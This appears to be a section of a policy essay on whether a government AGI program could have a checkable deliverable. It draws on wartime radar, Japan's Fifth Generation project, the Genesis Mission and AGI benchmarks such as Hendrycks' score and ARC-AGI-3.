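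A deeper problem with the comparison is that the armed forces requested radar for specific tasks, such as aiming a gun or finding a submarine. A government could run an AI program the same way, with separate requirements for breaking codes and planning supply routes. Martin and Halina already allow for crash programs on single tasks, and the Radiation Laboratory shows that a state can run a hundred of them at once in one organization. But such a program could succeed at every task on its list without anyone being able to say whether it had produced AGI.

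Supporters of an AGI program might answer that AGI is attractive precisely because one system could serve all of these users. Each user could test the system on its own work, and the developers could improve it until enough users were satisfied. This would be a reasonable way to spend public money, but it would make AGI the name of a research direction rather than something the program could deliver, which is roughly what the critics say it is.

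### A hundred million inferences per second

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, by contrast, began with a specification. After a three-year study, it founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) with private companies in 1982. The ministry counted four earlier generations of computers, beginning with vacuum tubes and transistors, and wanted the fifth to reason with stored knowledge. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

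ICOT's *Aim of the Project* proposes making logical inference from knowledge bases the core of future computing, and using logic programming to do it. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer draws conclusions from them. For example, the facts might be that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule might be that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Carla's grandparents, the computer applies the rule to the facts and finds Ann.

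The project measured speed in logical inferences per second, counting each application of a rule as roughly one inference. The early plans called for between 100 million and a billion inferences per second, at a time when a typical workstation performed about 100,000. No single processor could approach that speed, so the engineers had to make many processors work on one problem in parallel. They also had to develop a programming language for this, called KL1.

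The project reached the lower end of that range. Wolfgang Bibel, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reported in his June 1992 *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that parallel processing had enabled the machines to meet a target of 100 million inferences per second in KL1 (Bibel, 1992). In a number of cases the speed-up was nearly linear, meaning that doubling the number of processors nearly doubled the speed. This is hard to achieve because processors waste time waiting for each other's results.

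On three of the four questions, the Fifth Generation project therefore looks better than radar and about as good as the bomb. The planners specified the target years in advance, outsiders could check the speed, and the engineers had a stable speed target to work toward. The project fell short on the fourth question, which concerns purpose.

### Fast machines without customers

The machines found no real market, and two features of the specification help to explain why. First, it measured how fast a computer applied rules, but not whether the rules were any good. A computer that draws 100 million conclusions a second will still diagnose patients poorly if it works from an incomplete description of the disease. Second, it measured progress in inferences per second, which made sense only if the planners were right to bet that intelligence rests on logical inference.

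Second, the project's target stayed fixed while the rest of computing advanced. ICOT's specialized machines had to compete with ordinary workstations that became faster and cheaper every year and ran software companies already owned. ICOT adapted. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a history written for a hobby site, describes a two-year follow-on project from April 1993 that made KL1 run on ordinary Unix computers. ICOT also gave its software away, and it closed in March 1995.

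The atomic bomb did not have this problem, because no other technology was getting better at the same job. A stable target is an advantage only if it is still valuable by the time it is reached. The radar builders handled this risk by changing what they were building, which the Fifth Generation project's ten-year specification made much harder.

Bibel defends the project as research. Besides the gains from parallel processing, he thought it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and that it made reliable software easier to write. His *Evaluation Report* calls the amount of software the researchers wrote in KL1 in about two and a half years "nearly unbelievable", especially because parallel programs are notoriously hard to write. Bibel had spent his career on automated reasoning, so he was a sympathetic judge, and he disclosed his contacts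 with the project's researchers so readers could take them into account.

ICOT's 1992 *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* supports his view of the project's purpose. It explains that the engineers were to build the prototype to evaluate the technologies they had developed. By that standard, a working prototype with no buyers was a success. The project also advanced the study of parallel logic programming, and some computer scientists think it was ahead of its time. Developers now train AI systems on thousands of processors in parallel, although hardly any of them use logic programming.

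This defense is fair to the engineers, but it doesn't justify the specification. The ministry had promised an epoch-making computer and a foundation for artificial intelligence, and a speed of 100 million inferences per second provided neither. If the purpose was instead to train young engineers and explore parallel computing, the target usefully disciplined the team's work, but the public could learn very little from it about whether the money was well spent.

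Japan's specification did impress foreign governments. The US Department of Defense responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on computer hardware and artificial intelligence between 1983 and 1993. A country can therefore start a race by announcing a target, even if nobody knows yet whether reaching it would matter.

The Fifth Generation project is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible. It relied on hand-written rules and specialized machines, whereas today's AI systems learn from data and already have many paying users. The project is better evidence about how a government might define success. The army's tests at Fort Monroe measured accuracy because gunners needed it to hit aircraft, but computer scientists chose the Fifth Generation's measure, inferences per second, for themselves. A government that wrote a benchmark score into its definition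 of AGI would need an independent reason to think the score tracked what it wanted the system to do.

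## The 2024 call for an AGI program and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a crash program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It did not specify a test for whether AGI had been achieved. A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national AI effort that officials also compared with the Manhattan Project, although its purpose is scientific discovery rather than AGI. Trump's order set dates for a series of small tasks but did not define when the whole effort would be complete.

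### Two thresholds in one definition

All twelve members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Their first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

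Matching people and surpassing the best of them are different thresholds. If "human capabilities" means ordinary ones, a system would match them by doing everything about as well as a typical adult. To surpass the sharpest minds at every task, it would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best translator at translation, and so on. Many people would call that superintelligence rather than AGI.

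On a literal reading, a system has to meet both standards. The requirement to match people then adds nothing, because a system that beats the best people at everything also matches everyone else. A single task at which one person still does better would also keep the program open. AI systems have uneven abilities, so a few such tasks could remain long after AI had transformed most work.

The commissioners may instead have meant that AGI only has to match people, and that it would soon surpass them. The program would then finish earlier, perhaps by years. Congress could not budget for it without knowing which meaning was intended, and the commissioners named no test, list of tasks or judge that could settle that question.

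Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thought the passage looked like a late addition. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, which ran to nearly 800 pages and had a detailed section on AI competition. He suspected that some of its authors were testing the public's reaction to the idea. Both Ball and the trade publication MeriTalk quoted the definition with "usurp" where the commission's text has "surpass", so the wording may have changed around the time of publication.

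The commissioners were more specific about means. They wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which puts government orders ahead of everyone else's. Ball explained that the rating would not let the government seize private property, but would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, for capacity in existing data centers, and even for electrical transformers. Because the program had no finish line, there would be no set end to the public spending or to other buyers' wait.

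Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. But those contractors were working toward defined results, a bomb and a moon landing. A government can pay companies for research effort without specifying a result, so it could sign AGI contracts without defining AGI, but the contracts would then have no criterion for when payments should end.

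### A committee instead of a program

Congress ordered a committee on AGI, rather than a program, in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535 requires the defense secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study which technologies could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and its authority ends in December 2027.

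AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. A Senate bill would have put AGI in the committee's name, according to the tracking site Congress Docket, but the final act did not. The committee has to plan for several possible futures, and a vague term does little harm there. But it must also set "measurable goals" to guide spending, and it cannot measure progress toward AGI without writing its own definition.

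The commission's emphasis also changed. Its next report, the *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), highlights ten recommendations. One, on technology competition with China, is classified, and none of the other nine calls for an AGI program. The commissioners proposed a national goal called "Quantum First", for quantum computers to have an advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030.

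As a deliverable, this goal is much more like the bomb than the AGI recommendation was. It has a date and three fields of use, and success in cryptography would be easy to check by testing whether a quantum computer can break a given code. But the same list includes a recommendation that Congress make it a national objective to "unlock biology as a general-purpose technology" before the end of the decade. An official would find it as hard to say when that was finished as to say when AGI had been achieved.

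By August 2026 Kuiken was instead calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the use of data as an asset, along with the chips, models and other layers of technology that AI depends on.

### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

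Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument for a government AGI program in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, five months before the commission's report. In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, as officials realized how powerful the technology was becoming. He also thought the government should do so.

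Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to automate AI research, and the automated researchers to produce superintelligence soon afterward. He believed superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought a private company could not protect such a system from foreign spies, and that no chief executive should decide how to use it. The government could provide better security and a chain of command with long experience of dangerous weapons. The companies could work for the state, much as defense contractors do.

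His plan also required a great deal of construction. Ball, who was skeptical of the nuclear comparison, conceded that data centers costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion might suit something like a Manhattan Project. A data center has a stated capacity and a completion date, so managers could plan one in a way they could not plan AGI. Finishing one would show only that the program had the means to train larger systems.

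Aschenbrenner offered no test that officials could use to determine when the project had succeeded. His case depends less on such a test than on the United States being ahead of China when AI starts to improve very fast. He thought a lead of a year or two would leave time to work on safety, but a lead of a month or two would force the project to rush.

### Can a lead be a finish line?

Advocates can therefore reply that the deliverable is a lead over rivals, not a device. People can often tell who is ahead in a race without knowing exactly where it ends. The commissioners wrote that the contracts should serve "U.S. AGI leadership", and Kuiken told Axios that the country had to be the first mover. The bomb program also began as a race, against Germany.

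A lead is a poor finish line because a country can lose it. The United States completed the atomic bomb in 1945 and lost its monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. That test ended the American lead, even though the United States still had the bomb. Like the wartime radar program, a program to stay ahead in AI would have to keep improving what it built. It may well be worth paying for, but Congress should judge it as a permanent expense, like a navy.

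It may also be impossible to know who is ahead. Kuiken said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time and should not rely on the intelligence agencies for warning. If he is right, officials can never be confident enough of their lead to stop.

Even with good intelligence, officials would have to decide what to lead in. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasts it with the Chinese term "general AI", which also refers to broadly capable systems but puts more weight on uses such as raising factory productivity than on rivaling the human mind. The paper describes American companies as betting on the most powerful models, and Chinese companies as releasing cheap, open ones that spread widely and improve through use.

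In March 2026, when Luong's paper came out, the best American models were slightly ahead on most benchmarks. But developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, making this Chinese family the largest on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index at about a quarter of the price. The United States was thus arguably behind in adoption despite its lead in capability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion decides economic competition, adoption matters more than capability for a program that promises growth.

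A lead would be a better endpoint if it became permanent. Under Aschenbrenner's argument, this might happen if a country with automated researchers improved its systems so quickly that nobody could catch up. But officials would need to recognize when the lead had become permanent, which depends on what the leading systems can do. Advocates who define the goal as a lead therefore still need to specify a capability.

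### Apollo without the moon landing

Some supporters of a large AGI program reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the research organization RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that the bomb had a single use, while AGI will be valuable in many fields. They prefer the Apollo program as a model because it was public and civilian. They write that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today.

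They would spend the money on AI education, help for small businesses, and applications such as health care and cyber defense. They would also fund shared data, new power plants, and research on safety and neglected approaches to AGI. They warn that a secret military program would make the public distrust AI and could start a race that the United States might lose, because China can build energy infrastructure very quickly.

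These are good arguments for openness, but Apollo is an odd model for a program with no end point. In 1961 President Kennedy asked for a man to land on the moon and return safely before the end of the decade, and in 1969 people around the world watched it happen on television. Apollo had as clear a deliverable as the bomb, and a clearer deadline. Chessen and Martell's proposal keeps Apollo's breadth and public character but has no equivalent of the moon landing. They do ask for practical applications with measurable results, and each could have its own test, as each radar set did.

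In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear comparisons in general are steering AI policy off course, and that analysts have paid too little attention to the Manhattan Project framing in particular. One of her examples is Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

Gibbons accepts that nuclear weapons illustrate the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. But a president who launches a weapon causes the harm directly, whereas the harm from an AI model comes after its release, from what other people do with it. This difference also affects what counts as a deliverable, because the army knew what it would do with a bomb, but the developers of a general AI system cannot list its uses when they release it. Gibbons wants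 the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would reduce the time available.

### The Genesis Mission's deadlines

Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission's deliverable is a platform for using AI in science. The Department of Energy must combine supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories, which government researchers and their partners will use to work on a list of national problems.

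The order gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines, counted in days from the signing. They work out as follows:

| Deadline | What the secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Submit a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| March 24, 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more datasets |
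| July 22, 2026 | Review laboratories and factories that could run experiments under AI direction |
| August 21, 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026, then yearly | Report to the president on the platform and its results |

Most of these tasks are easy to check. For example, anyone who sees the list of challenges can count them. But nearly all of the tasks produce inventories, plans or reports. Only the August deadline concerns a working system, and the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" it, subject to available money. The order set no level of performance for the demonstration, such as the accuracy that the army checked when it tested gun-laying radar.

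The order names fields for the challenges, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but leaves the secretary to choose the specific challenges. Some could have clear endpoints, such as a fusion plant that supplies more electricity than it uses. But the program cannot finish by completing its list of challenges, because the secretary must update the list every year to reflect progress, new needs and the administration's priorities.

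Regular updates make sense for research. The MIT Radiation Laboratory also kept adding projects, but its military users could reject equipment that did not work. The Department of Energy proposes the Genesis challenges, runs the platform and reports on the results. The president's science adviser reviews the list of challenges, and the annual report goes to the president, but the order does not require anyone to publish it. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the program as a whole, though they may be able to judge individual discoveries.

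Ownership of the results is also unclear. A commentary from the media company CAFE contrasts the bomb, which the government owned, with the platform, which the government is building with private partners on commercial terms still to be settled. The order initially left this question open, telling the secretary to write policies on ownership and licensing. It also made the work depend on available funding from Congress.

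### Doubling the productivity of science

The Department of Energy announced an overall goal for the mission that is not in Trump's order. According to its *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the mission will "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade".

The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity by 2035, but the Department of Energy did not give a starting value or a way to measure productivity. If the department counts papers, AI could double the total by helping researchers write more of them, without any increase in discoveries. If it counts discoveries, someone has to decide how much each one matters, which can take decades. Even if productivity doubled on an agreed measure, the department would still have to show that its platform was responsible, because scientists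 will also be using commercial AI systems.

The department expects the platform, "once complete", to be the most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built. Its engineers may well be able to complete it, but that would not show that science had become more productive. Japan's Fifth Generation computers similarly reached their speed target but did not attract customers.

### "Super Intelligence" and a cure for cancer

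By late 2026 the White House was using the term "Super Intelligence" for its AI policy. On its website si.gov, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it says that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win, and that the rewards will go to "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem". The site lists the Genesis Mission as the flagship program for science.

The site also promotes "SI literacy" for schoolchildren and quotes Trump as saying that the United States is already the leader in SI, so the term seems to cover AI in use today as well as any future system that surpasses human ability. The United States could then claim to be winning without building anything researchers would call superintelligence. The contest would have no end point, however, because an ecosystem can always grow. The White House does not say whether it measures size by companies, users,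 computing power or exports, so officials could choose whichever measure put the United States ahead.

In a November 2026 column for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute urged Trump to make curing cancer the Genesis Mission's single goal, to be achieved before his term ends in January 2029. Thayer calls this goal "very doable" and offers it as an alternative to the race to build AI systems that create their own successors. He thinks the main obstacle in medical research may now be computing power rather than ideas, and writes that AI developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the mission.

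A cure for cancer would have an obvious purpose, since the disease kills about 600,000 Americans a year, but it is less clear as a deliverable. Cancer is a large group of diseases with different causes, so there may be no single cure, and Thayer does not say whether success means new drugs, fewer deaths or no deaths. The deadline is also implausible. New cancer drugs usually spend years in trials, partly because doctors have to wait to see how long patients survive, and faster computers cannot shorten that wait much.

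Thayer acknowledges that Presidents Nixon and Biden both launched campaigns against cancer that did not achieve their goals. A narrower goal, such as halving deaths from one type of cancer by a given year, would be easier to specify and check, though probably not by 2029. He also wants AI companies to devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving users rather than to improving their own systems. That target would be more practical than a cure for cancer because outside evaluators working inside the companies could measure it.

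## Test scores as a definition of AGI

The China commission and the Department of Energy announced goals without saying how to measure them. Some AI researchers have tried to be more exact. One group defines AGI as a full score across a list of human mental abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, and releases a new set when AI catches up. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third set, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

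### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its 33 authors do not usually agree about AI. They include Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind today's systems and now warns of their dangers, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long thought those methods overrated.

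They turned the description into a test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a layer of broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

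"A Definition of AGI" gives 10 points to each of ten broad abilities and divides those points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for discovering an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. GPT-5 missed half the induction points and the sorting point, so it scored 7 out of 10. An evaluator adds the ten results to get the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI.

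| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The models scored zero for storing memories because they fail at everyday tasks, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day or sticking to a format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Developers get around it by letting models read very long documents at the start of each task, but the authors think this takes a lot of computation and will fail for work that builds up over weeks.

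These scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still took its AI scores from the original table. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) gave a 50% chance that a model would score 95% or more by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, the forecast assumes that only continual learning needs a breakthrough and that ordinary research and engineering can close the other gaps.

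This is a far better specification than anything in the commission's report. A program manager could see from the list that current systems lack long-term memory and assign people to work on it. But the list does not include a method for building it, whereas the bomb's physicists could calculate much of what their engineers had to do.

Outsiders can repeat the tests, but the authors accept that different people will arrive at different scores. The definition consists of task descriptions with examples, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and developers cannot simply train on a fixed set of answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that the definition also leaves open whether prompted performance is enough and how to treat different memory conditions. Suppose a company adds a program that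 saves notes between conversations. One grader might credit the system with long-term memory, while another might dismiss the notes as a workaround. Up to 10 points would depend on that judgment, so a government contract based on the score would have to specify how to treat such notes.

The paper also warns that its score does not measure economic value or directly predict automation. It separately defines several other kinds of AI, including one that can attack critical infrastructure through computer networks and one that can do all AI research without people, and notes that these could arrive before or after AGI. A defense ministry might therefore have the system it wanted at a score of 60%, or still lack it at 100%.

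### How the weights choose the winner

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and concede that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which presents a framework for interpreting AI performance, draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the total score to sensorimotor ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch. A system that scored zero on the sensorimotor half could score at most 50% overall in the LAPITHS framework.

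An invented example with three systems and three abilities shows how much such choices matter. The last three columns combine the same scores in different ways.

| System | Mathematics | Memory | Vision | Equal weights | Memory counts double | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 56 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 42 | 54 | 58 | 53 |
| C | 98 | 2 | 98 | 66 | 50 | 27 |

With equal weights, A beats B by 60 to 54. If memory counts double, B wins by 58 to 55. The ranking depends on the weights only because each system is better than the other at something, which is common among leading AI models. AI capability is in this sense a multi-dimensional frontier. Developers can advance in several directions, so anyone who sets a threshold for AGI has to decide how much progress in one direction is worth in another.

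System C comes first with equal weights, even though it has almost no memory. It comes last under the geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so that one very low score pulls down the whole result. If a government had set a pass mark of 58, A and C would pass with equal weights, only B would pass if memory counted double, and none would pass under the geometric mean.

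The disagreement does not matter for a perfect system, because a score of 100 in every ability gives 100 under any weights and either kind of mean. The weights therefore cannot affect when a system reaches AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, only how far away it seems. But requiring perfection has the same drawback as the commission's phrase "at every task", because a single remaining gap would keep the program from ending. Khoja's forecast uses 95% instead, and with equal weights a system could reach that with full marks in nine abilities and half marks in memory. Under the geometric mean, the same system would score 93% and fall short.

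### One missing ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average treats strength in one ability as if it could make up for the absence of another. In people, reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on long-term memory. An engineer would similarly expect the weakest part of a machine to limit the whole. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages called generalized means:

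$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the score for one ability, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean. Lowering p further gives weak abilities more weight, until only the weakest one counts.

In the version of the scores that Fourati used, GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%, but its geometric mean was only 16%. GPT-4 had an average of 27% and a geometric mean of 0%. GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handled a zero. Any zero score makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for storing memories with a tiny positive number. A score of 1% there would raise the geometric mean to about 39%, though users would hardly notice the difference in memory.

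To avoid relying on one value of p, Fourati averages the results for all values from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on the second ARC-AGI test, about 10% to 18% depending on the model's settings, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This comparison is weak support for the averaged score, since the test covers one kind of reasoning and a measure of general ability need not match it.

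Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the basic criticism, writing that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. A government could go further and require a minimum in every ability. Fourati thinks that counting only the weakest ability is a poor way to track progress, because the score rises only when that ability improves. The weakest score would work better as a condition for final payment, though somebody would still have to choose the abilities and the minimum.

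*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids a single total. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, it classifies systems by the breadth of their abilities and how well they perform, and considers separately how much autonomy people give them. It measures performance against people's, so a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. A system can therefore be rated superhuman at one task and mediocre in general. A crash program could adopt one of the levels as its target, but it would then need a list of the tasks that count toward breadth, and choosing those tasks would reopen the argument about weights.

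### Three generations of puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. He wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, since a system trained on enough examples can look intelligent without being able to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

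The first version of ARC-AGI consists of puzzles on small colored grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that each puzzle has two to six worked examples of a hidden rule, such as moving every object as if gravity were pulling it. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

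The second version has the same format but harder puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The human score of 100% is therefore the group's combined score, and a typical person would score lower.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 game-like environments and gave players no instructions. The system has to explore each game, work out how it behaves and what the goal is, and then plan a way to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring at launch, which compared the number of actions an AI took with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

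$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scored 25% for that level. If it needed 100, it scored 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error, and the cap means an AI gains nothing by using fewer actions than the human.

| Version | Released | Nearly solved | Time taken |
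|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Above 90% by July 2026 | Less than seven years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Above 90% by July 2026 | About 16 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026, with OpenAI's settings | Less than six months |

In July, the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% on both of the older tests. It scored only 7.8% on the third version, but the best model at launch had scored 0.37%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had put Sol's predecessor at 0.43%. Alberto suggested that AI would master the third version by the end of the year if the trend held. Later in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it.

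### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results for Astra, each from a different harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and prompts. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own settings, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations.

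| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra's reasoning effort made little difference to its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with extended reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run.

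OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled its researchers, since the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. They raised the score to 38.3% by turning on the two settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that developers may use general settings that every customer can turn on, but not a harness made for the test. He acknowledged that the companies' different settings might make comparisons unfair.

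ARC Prize had good reason to be strict about custom harnesses. In tests with Duke University, an earlier Claude model using a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence in the first result had come from the people who built the harness. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, store Astra's own reasoning and contain no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers cannot use the adapter. That makes scores obtained with it a poor basis for ranking companies, but it does not mean that Astra failed to solve the games.

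Which score matters therefore depends on what it is used for. A government buying a finished system would get the model and its software, so 99.9% would be more relevant. ARC Prize, which wants to compare models, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra has not yet done that. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result, although its official leaderboard allowed no custom harnesses at launch. A contract that promised payment for 95% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness would have led to a dispute.

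Comparisons with earlier models and with people also need care. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that on 96% of levels Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. That is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players.

### Moved goalposts or modest tests

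OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% score as reaching the test's ceiling. ARC Prize agrees that Astra solved what the third version of the test was built to measure, and calls the result a step change. But the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had also said when it released the test that solving it would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

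Some observers see this as moving the goalposts. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business research firm Forrester, calls it the biggest mistake that independent judges of AI keep making. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the 2025 definition but turned to a different list of ten tasks when executives claimed that Astra was AGI. The charge is a little unfair to him, since the tasks come from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in late 2024, before the definition existed. ARC Prize's predictions support the charge better. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games, but Astra did better than the typical person on that measure.

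Alternatively, each test may have measured less than people had hoped. Cognizant's researchers trained a very small model only on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on a single chip, and report that it solved about 76% of the first version's public set. Nobody would call that model generally intelligent. It scored only about 17% on the second version, so this narrow training worked much less well on the harder puzzles. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the second version was a low bar, meant to advance research and never to identify AGI.

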